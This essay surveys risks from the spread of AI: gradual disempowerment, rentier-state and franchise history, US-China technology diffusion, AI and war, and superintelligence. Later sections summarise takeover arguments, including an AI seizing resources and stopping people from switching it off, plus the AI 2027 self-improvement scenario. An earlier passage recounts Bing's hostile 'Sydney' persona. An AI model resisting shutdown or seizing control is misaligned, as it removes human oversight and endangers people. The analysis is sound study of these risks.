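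Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That also makes its importance hard to test.

### How one loss leads to another

People usually expect governments, markets and public opinion to restrain one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this mutual influence can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes.

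Suppose a haulage company replaces some of its drivers with AI. Its profits rise, while the drivers' union loses members and money. The company can then outspend the union when it lobbies for looser rules on driverless lorries and runs advertising that makes human drivers look dangerous. Looser rules let the company and its rivals replace more drivers, so the union is even weaker when the next law is debated.

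Fixing a problem in one system can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If voters gain more direct control over the government instead, whoever can shape their opinions gains power too.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, that limit would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data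 of later models. Some models from other companies then imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that culture is escaping human control, because people did much of the spreading and AI companies now usually train their models not to imitate Sydney.

### Richer but less powerful

In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people remain well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, and households direct 70 of them through their spending. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, of which households direct 100. They can buy 43 per cent more than before, but their share has fallen from 70 to 10 per cent. The other 900 units might go into data centres and power stations that serve other AI systems.

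In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. If a household's income rises by half but AI companies' demand for land and energy triples the cost of food, housing and heating, the household can afford only half as much of them as before, though entertainment might be almost free.

Relative disempowerment could easily look like success, because it could come with fast growth, less crime and efficient public services. It is not obviously harmful in itself. The average person already directs a negligible part of the world economy, and most people would probably accept a smaller share of a much larger one. The danger comes later, if the interests of those who run the economy conflict with other people's, and those people can no longer influence the outcome.

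Similar warnings are older than the term. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would help people get what they can measure, which is often a poor substitute for what they want. A police force could use it to reduce reported crime without making anybody safer. In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which automated companies trade mainly with one another because dealing with people slows them down. Eventually the web no longer needs human workers or customers. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. This is a personal judgement that no available data could confirm.

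### What do oil states show?

Some governments get their income largely from sources that depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine used them as a model for the future in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these help people earn more, but this reason is much weaker for a government that sells oil. If AI companies provided most of a state's revenue, its rulers would be in a similar position, and unlike oil, AI would not run out.

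Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* by considering how social classes depend on one another. A feudal lord was powerful but still needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and industrialists needed factory workers. With good enough robots, a family that owned a car factory could switch it to making household robots that would grow the family's food and clean its house. The family would need few employees and would sell little that a government could tax. Carvalho presents this as part of a worst case, not a forecast.

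A large democracy would have to change a great deal before it resembled an oil state. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the American federal government raised about 49 per cent of its revenue from individual income tax in the 2024 financial year, 35 per cent from payroll taxes and only 11 per cent from tax on company profits. Investors and business owners pay part of the income tax, but if two-thirds of it came from wages, taxes on work provided about 68 per cent of federal revenue.

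Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and was also under a long-lived autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with this record. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers of resource-rich autocracies tend to provide generous welfare when they face a serious threat of revolt. In those cases people had leverage even though the state did not need their taxes.

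Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. It found limited support for three explanations: rulers used oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, they spent it on repression, or oil brought wealth without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

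But oil exporters may have been authoritarian for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using records going back to 1800, and found no general resource curse. In *The Big Oil Change*, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed these data and accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries had begun to collect oil income that foreign companies used to keep.

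Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner think in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any such curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. He attributes this to oil money paying for public services, which gives the rich less reason to fear that voters will tax them. This may not apply to AI, because its owners would be among the rich whom voters wanted to tax.

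Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil in 1969, and by early 2025 its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or about $300,000 per citizen. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, the essay's example of failure, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions explain Norway's success.

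Overall, the studies suggest that oil can help an existing autocrat stay in power, but not that it usually destroys an established democracy. That is mildly reassuring for countries where AI companies may one day pay most of the tax. However, even the richest oil states need people as soldiers, police officers and officials, and AI might replace those people too.

### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

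Kulveit and colleagues rely on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects to get taxes and soldiers. Carvalho puts more weight on fear, arguing that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories.

There is good evidence that unrest helped extend the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the English farm labourers' riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. But the labourers gained little from the Reform Act of 1832. Military service seems to have helped as well. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War, Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men.

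The Act of 1918 is also evidence against the theory. It gave women the vote only from the age of 30, although many of those who had worked in the munitions factories were younger. New Zealand had given all women the vote in 1893 without such a war. Prussia conscripted its men for most of the nineteenth century, but until 1918 it gave more weight to the votes of those who paid more tax. Kulveit and colleagues also count public education among the benefits that people gained because states needed them. Yet Agustina Paglayan, whose research they cite, found that European and Latin American states expanded primary schooling after civil wars, partly to teach obedience.

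Rulers who need workers can also coerce them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce across the continent. English peasants gradually gained higher pay and freedom from serfdom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land.

Some economists attribute the spread of the vote to competition within the elite. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the British elite favoured a wider franchise because it pushed politicians to provide public services such as clean water instead of favours for a few. If so, the vote depended less on the need for people's labour, and might survive if that need disappeared.

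History therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. Being useful to a ruler gave people power when they could organise and refuse to cooperate, but it was not enough on its own to secure political rights, and those rights also had other sources.

### Could voters act before they lose influence?

People can keep the vote even if their wages fall. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, workers still receive about 45 per cent of national income in 2030, so they would have some time to respond while governments still needed them.

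If AI lowers wages and shifts income to owners, a majority of voters would also have more to gain from taxing AI profits. Suppose the average income in a country is $100,000, but the middle voter earns $60,000. If the government taxes all income at 20 per cent and shares the revenue equally, that voter pays $12,000 and receives $20,000, a gain of $8,000. If AI raises the average income to $150,000 but cuts the middle voter's to $40,000, that voter pays $8,000 under the same tax and receives $30,000, a gain of $22,000.

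Voters do not always act on that reason. The top rate of American federal income tax was 70 per cent in 1980 and is 37 per cent now, even though incomes have become much more unequal. Carvalho also expects governments to be short of money just as more people need help. Governments might then have to negotiate with AI companies over new taxes, and the companies could demand a say in how the money is spent.

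Property gives people some protection too. Someone who loses a job keeps any house, savings or shares they own, and the courts will defend their ownership. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most people could not live on dividends. Ownership may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrialists even though they began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth. Their decline took generations, though, and left many of them rich.

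Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that people can have power without working. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. Carvalho considers the American public pension system unaffordable but thinks no government could survive abolishing it. However, pensioners have advantages that a young person who never found work would lack. They paid into the system for decades, many own their homes, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Other people who lived on public money have fared worse. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief generally lost the right to vote.

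Taxes, property and pensions depend on a state that obeys its own laws. States have done this partly because their security forces might refuse to act against the public. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer people to carry out its orders. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases reduced later protests. People still run those systems, but the finding suggests that AI can weaken protest long before it replaces most workers. Automating the police and army is probably more dangerous to democracy than a fall in wages, because it could take away people's means of defending their other interests.

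### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that theories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. This criticism applies to Kulveit and colleagues and to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI building up until society collapses. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise. Professionals displaced by AI may be better at this than the machine-breakers of the 1810s. People whose jobs depend on AI would probably organise on the other side, so open conflict is more likely than a smooth decline.

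Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, so countries could follow very different paths. People may even change AI's course before it becomes very capable, because they act on what they expect it to do. Jedlička calls such a change of course a "social singularity".

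This is a fair criticism of the theory's most fatalistic passages, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, and they think people can still intervene. They see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because firms would have a strong incentive to evade them and countries that adopted them alone might fall behind. Neither side has a way to estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with these pressures.

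Past resistance is not very encouraging, since machine-breaking did not save the hand-loom weavers' trade. Hollywood writers had more success in 2023, when they struck for almost five months and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI, but they had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. A strike by people whom employers no longer need would achieve little, so strikes are likely to work only if they come early. Jedlička accepts that a decline could continue for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

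### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about how much power to hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

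Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three companies compete for customers and for influence over regulation, so their leaders' statements are poor evidence of what the companies will do.

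Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single car but offers little protection against a gradual loss of control. A transport ministry might let AI drive the buses, then plan the routes, then draft the traffic laws, and finally decide appeals against fines. Each step could look like handing over one more task.

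## How does the spread of AI shift power between countries?

A country that restricted AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that did not. The size of the gap would depend on where national power comes from. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that long-run advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, which may not be the country that invents it.

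### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the IMF's magazine, Wellisz (2024) summarizes Ding's claim that long-run growth comes from broad use of a technology across many sectors rather than dominance of a few industries. Ding was arguing against the theory of leading sectors, which holds that a country rises by being the first to dominate a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles, chemicals or semiconductors, and by keeping the profits while others try to catch up.

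Both theories can look right, depending on when the countries are compared. Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One quickly doubles the size of an industry that makes up 2 per cent of its economy, which makes it about 2 per cent richer. The other spreads a technology that raises productivity by 20 per cent across half of its economy, for a gain of 10 per cent. If that gain arrives evenly over forty years, the second country gains only 0.25 per cent a year and stays behind for the first eight years, even though it ends up richer.

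Ding's first case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. He gives more weight to the slow spread of iron machinery into many trades than to cotton, Britain's most spectacular industry. Britain had more ordinary mechanics than France who could install and repair machines and adapt them to other jobs, although France had excellent schools for elite engineers.

The second case is the rise of the United States. Germany led in the most scientific of the new industries, and by 1913 its companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. But American manufacturers had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Many of their engineers trained at colleges that Congress funded with land grants from 1862. Compared with a British manufacturing worker in 1913, an American produced about twice as much and a German about a fifth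 more, according to the economic historian Stephen Broadberry.

Japan made about half of the world's semiconductors in 1988, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, Ding's explanation for why it did not is that American businesses adopted computers more widely and could draw on a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

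The winners all had what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools, training and professional standards that give a country many people able to apply a technology. A few brilliant laboratories may be enough to invent something, but adapting it to breweries, shipyards and hospitals takes many competent engineers.

### Objections to Ding's theory

Each case has other explanations. The United States had about twice Britain's population by 1913, and plenty of land and coal. Japan's share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, which left its banks with bad loans for years. Colleges may also train engineers because industry is already hiring them, so good technical education could be partly a result of diffusion. Ding compared a larger set of countries and found that those with stronger software-engineering education computerised faster. The larger sample helps make up for the small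 number of case studies, but it does less to show whether education led to diffusion or the reverse.

A more serious objection for AI is that the theory assumes countries can get access to the technology. Past inventors found it hard to keep a technology to themselves. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, yet Samuel Slater memorized the design of a cotton mill, left in 1789, and had one running in Rhode Island the next year. An advanced chip factory is too complex for one person to reproduce from memory. If one country can cut others off from chips, its lead in that single industry gives it some control over how widely they can use AI, which makes the two theories less clearly opposed.

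AI may also need less skill infrastructure than electricity did, because it can help with its own installation. A short lead could matter much more if AI greatly sped up AI research, as people who fear a race to superintelligence expect. Ding's cases cannot test either possibility.

### The United States and China in 2026

On the leading-sector view, the United States is ahead. Its companies have the best models, although the best Chinese one was only about three months behind at the start of December. It leads by more in chips, with nearly three-quarters of the AI computing power added since 2022. The United States and China together have about 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, a broader measure of computing, according to a Microsoft report quoted in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Since October 2022 the American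 government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times.

Under Ding's theory, the three-month gap looks unimportant, since a model slightly behind the best is good enough for most office work. The chip shortage could matter more, because running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power even after training.

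Ding told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is also better at spreading technology. In a 2023 paper, introduced in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he found China much weaker at diffusion than most accounts suggest. On a widely used index, China's average rank was about 14th for measures of innovation but about 47th for measures of diffusion. Ding also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

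That evidence is becoming outdated. More than 500 Chinese universities now offer degrees in AI, though their quality surely varies. In August 2025 the Chinese government adopted its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for use of AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China may miss these targets, but they cover the whole economy, so the government is evidently no longer thinking only about leading sectors.

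Adoption figures don't clearly show whether the United States or China is ahead. Microsoft estimated that 33.0 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st in the world. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* reports that official Chinese statistics for 2025 put use at 36.5 per cent of the population, more than double Microsoft's estimate for China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China.

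Ding's theory is about productive use across many industries, which neither figure measures. Singapore, at 64.3 per cent, is far ahead of the United States in Microsoft's ranking but is unlikely to become the leading world power. A country's power also depends on its size and on what people do with the technology. A better test would be a single survey asking firms in both countries which tasks they use AI for and what they have reorganised around it.

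### How wide is the gap between North and South?

Microsoft's reports also compare the global North, roughly the richer countries, with the global South. They estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period, so a person who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who uses one all day. The figures up to the first quarter of 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a news summary of Microsoft's next report.

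| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups over this period, so the ratio between them barely changed. When two groups follow the same S-curve of adoption at different times, the gap in percentage points widens while the earlier group is climbing fastest and closes later. So these figures can't show whether the South is only adopting AI later or will stay behind.

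The doubt about China also affects this comparison. Microsoft's averages imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South as Microsoft defines it, so it must include China. If the official Chinese figure is closer to the truth, the South's average would be about four points higher and the gap would be at least a third smaller.

Part of the gap comes from basic infrastructure. In the first-quarter report, 90.1 per cent of people in the North had internet access, against 65.7 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's level of access and its new internet users adopted AI at the same rate as its current ones, about 21 per cent of its people would have used AI instead of 15.4 per cent, closing nearly half the gap. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated.

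AI adoption also depends on how well models work in a country's language. On one standard test, a 2023 OpenAI model scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while the gap for a 2024 model was 9 points. Microsoft thinks better performance in Japanese and Korean helped adoption rise so fast in Japan and South Korea. Developers can improve a model's performance in a language without anyone building local infrastructure, but they have more reason to do so for Japanese than for a language whose speakers have little money to spend.

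### Could AI widen the income gap between countries?

There is no good measurement yet of AI's effect on income gaps between countries, so the arguments on both sides are inferences.

Late adoption does lasting damage only if the technology keeps improving. If AI raised every country's income once, by 10 per cent, a country that adopted it ten years late would eventually catch up. But if AI adds 2 per cent a year to incomes for several decades, an early adopter will stay about 22 per cent richer than an otherwise identical country that is always ten years behind it.

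Poor countries could also lose work they already have. Many have grown by selling cheaper labour. In the Philippines, for example, call centres and similar services employed about 1.8 million people in 2024. Suppose an American company pays $12,000 a year for an agent in Manila instead of $45,000 for one at home. If AI can do the work for $6,000, the company saves another $6,000, but the Philippines loses $12,000 and an AI supplier, probably American, receives $6,000. The supplier's profits are then taxable mainly in a country that was already rich. A foreign supplier, or its government, could also raise the price or cut off access once local firms depended on it.

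Cheap models have the opposite effect. A free model that answers medical questions fairly well is worth more to a clinic with no doctor than to a hospital with fifty. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that use of DeepSeek's free models was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, helped by partnerships with the Chinese company Huawei. Such models may be more widely used than measured, because studies that track visits to chatbot websites, as RAND (2026) did in 135 countries, miss companies that run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

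Mobile money is an encouraging precedent. Kenya had few bank branches when M-Pesa began letting people send money by phone in 2007. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that it had lifted about 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of poverty by 2014. It reached villages quickly because many people already had phones, and AI could spread the same way wherever people have phones and a connection. But M-Pesa gave poor people a service they had lacked without competing with what they sold. AI both provides new services and competes with what people sell, so its overall effect on a country probably depends on how much of the country's income comes from work that AI can do from abroad.

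### Sensors, speed and nuclear weapons

In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe lists several ways fairly ordinary AI could make war more likely. For example, better sensors threaten nuclear deterrence, and AI could add to that threat by sorting through satellite images and signals from underwater microphones.

The danger can rise suddenly. Suppose a country hides ten missile launchers, and an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the enemy will find all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so a first strike would be reckless. At 95 per cent per launcher, it would find all ten about 60 per cent of the time. A first strike would still be very risky, but the country with the launchers could no longer be sure that its enemy would think so, and might prepare to fire at the first warning.

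No country has publicly shown that it can reliably track another's submarines, which are the hardest weapons to find. AI can also help the side that is hiding, for example by designing better decoys. The incentive that reliable tracking would create is well understood, but whether AI will create it is conjecture.

Another danger is that automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, which Dafoe mentions as a "flash war". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by more than 5 per cent within minutes. Prices mostly recovered within half an hour, partly because an exchange had automatically paused trading, but there is no equivalent body above two armies to pause the fighting.

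### Why shifts in power make agreements hard to keep

The other main route to war that Dafoe describes is what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two countries may both prefer an agreement to a war but still fight, because the one gaining power cannot bind itself to keep the agreement later.

Suppose two countries dispute a province that yields $100 million a year. The stronger country would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost each side the equivalent of $10 million a year. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = $60 million a year to the stronger country and $20 million to its rival. Both would do better if they split the income 65 to 35.

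Now suppose AI will transform the rival's army within five years and cut the stronger country's chance of winning to 20 per cent. After that, the rival could expect $70 million a year from a war, so it would leave the declining country at most $30 million. Even if the rival handed over the entire income for the first five years, the declining country would average less than $39 million a year over forty years, which is less than it could expect from attacking now.

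The declining country's incentive to attack depends on how fast power shifts. If the same change took a century, the country could keep up to about $70 million a year on average over those forty years without fighting, and would have no reason to attack. If Ding is right that technology shifts power through slow diffusion, this route to war is less dangerous than it first appears.

Germany in 1914 is a partial precedent. Its generals feared that Russia's new railways and larger army would make a war unwinnable by about 1917, and some argued for fighting sooner. Historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision to go to war. Graham Allison, whom Dafoe cites, counted 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a leading one, and 12 ended in war. Critics dispute several of the cases. One of the peaceful cases was the United States overtaking Britain,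 which is also Ding's best example of diffusion.

An arms agreement would be one way to limit military competition over AI, but Dafoe points out that the peaceful and military uses of general-purpose technologies are hard to separate. Inspectors can count missiles and, with more trouble, could count chips, but the same chips can be used to plan deliveries or air raids.

### How soon could armed forces change?

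Ding and Dafoe studied how electricity affected armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021). They conclude that a general-purpose technology affects military strength broadly and after a long delay, and that much of the effect comes indirectly through the civilian economy. Such a technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in it.

The dates are consistent with a long delay between the arrival of electricity and its main effects on warfare. Navies used electric searchlights and electrically fired mines in the nineteenth century, but these changed warfare only slightly. Radio helped the Japanese fleet find the Russians at Tsushima in 1905, and radar helped Britain survive the air attacks of 1940, nearly sixty years after the first public power stations opened. The indirect effects may have been even larger. The United States could not have built some 300,000 military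 aircraft during the Second World War without aluminium, which takes huge amounts of electricity to smelt.

If AI followed the same timetable, starting from the release of ChatGPT, its largest military effects would come well after 2050. They will probably come sooner, because a new model can reach thousands of drones as a software update, whereas a navy had to rewire or replace its ships. In Ukraine, some drones already use AI to stay on their target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Such uses are documented, as the use of searchlights was, but neither shows that the balance of power between the great powers has shifted.

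Armed forces are also slow to adopt AI, because they buy equipment over many years, train officers in established methods and have good reason to distrust a system they can't fully test before a war. An army that has used AI to rebuild its supply, maintenance and planning will probably gain more than one that has only bought drones that use AI, but rivals will find the rebuilding harder to see. Governments may therefore overrate an enemy's weapons and miss slower changes in its strength, or start a dangerous race for a lead in AI models that matters less than they think.

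## How do these risks differ from those of superintelligence?

People who fear superintelligence also worry about a race for better AI models, but their worry is that the winner might build a system that nobody can control. In most of the harms described so far, AI systems do what their owners want, and the damage comes from what millions of people, firms and governments do with them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous, which rests on two claims. The first is that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have a harmful or pointless goal. The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so the AI would have a reason to seize what people need and to stop them from switching it off. For example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly imagined a machine that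 takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers.

| | Risks from the spread of AI | Risks from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm | Many people and organisations responding to ordinary incentives | One or more AI systems with goals that people did not intend |
| Ability needed | Today's models are enough to overload schools and courts; a wide loss of political influence would take much better ones | Far above human ability in nearly every field |
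| Speed | Usually years or decades, though a market crash can take weeks | Perhaps days or months once AI improves itself rapidly |
| Warning | Early harm is visible but hard to attribute to AI | Weaker models misbehave, but the final failure may come without notice |
| Can people reverse it? | Often, though the cost rises with time | Probably not |
| Where people could intervene | Many places, including employers, schools, banks and regulators | Mainly a few AI developers and chip suppliers |

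The rows on speed and reversal describe only typical cases. A lasting loss of political influence, for example, might be as hard to undo as a takeover by a machine. The risks differ most clearly in who would have to act differently to prevent them. The only company able to build a dangerous system could prevent the disaster by not building it, at least until a rival caught up, but a single employer that refused to replace its staff would hardly change the labour market.

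### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence taking control. Accumulative risk is the risk that smaller harms gradually wear down a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, until a shock it would once have survived destroys it.

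In the decisive case, a single system has access to almost everything. More computing power helps it obtain still more, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each disrupt part of society, and the disruptions make one another worse where those parts connect.

Modest increases in several risks can multiply into a much larger one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country suffers a serious shock once every ten years and collapses only if its power grid, payment system and government all fail. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three fail in one shock in a thousand, or about once in 10,000 years. If AI raises each chance fourfold, to 40 per cent, collapse becomes 64 times as likely, with all three failing in 6.4 per cent of shocks, or about once in 156 years.

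Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed most people's trust in what they read, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

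One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020 and made up the loss the following year, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies can't recover from them. The scenario also depends on a deliberate attack, so it is partly a case of misuse.

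Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulating harms are hard to track and proposes monitoring them for signs that a society is approaching a dangerous threshold. Nobody yet knows where such thresholds are. Gradual disempowerment might not cross one, because people could lose influence while power grids, markets and public services continued to work well.

### Can outside limits hold back a leap in ability?

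Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a company develops it. Many of the limits on its power therefore lie outside the technology, in laws, slow-moving organisations and experiments that take time. An AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. Suppose a new drug takes two years of laboratory research and eight years of trials on patients. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster, the drug still takes just over eight years.

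The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence. The key assumption is that no slow step in AI research has to be done by people. Suppose AI works a hundred times as fast as people. If it does half the work on a project, the project goes only about twice as fast, because the human half takes as long as before. If it does 90 per cent, the project goes about nine times as fast, and if it does everything, a hundred times. Progress could therefore look manageable for years and then accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last human steps.

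Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer who worked on *AI 2027*, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He expects AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious users such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users will set the pace. It identifies AI companies, governments and armed forces as the users who matter most. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.

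Alexander also doubts that slow experiments are a fixed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety concerns restricted how quickly the cars could gather experience on real roads. Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If future AI can learn as much from each experience as people do, it may need far fewer experiments.

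Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that Alexander had mostly not engaged with their argument. They also dispute how deeply professionals use AI. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while they cite a survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Others in the survey used AI for tasks such as transcribing notes. Both figures could be right, since "clinical decisions" may include looking up a dose.

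Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is more convincing about hospitals than about AI companies. Drug trials limit what an AI company can sell to patients, but not how fast it can train a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor think many research problems must still be solved before AI can improve itself, and that even then it would face outside limits. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does become able to improve itself.

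### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the online magazine Asterisk. They define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, equally well but faster and cheaper. They agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave much like earlier technologies, and people who lose tasks to it can probably move to other tasks. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all.

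The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is near. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They do not think anyone can build strong AGI purely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the outside world at that world's pace.

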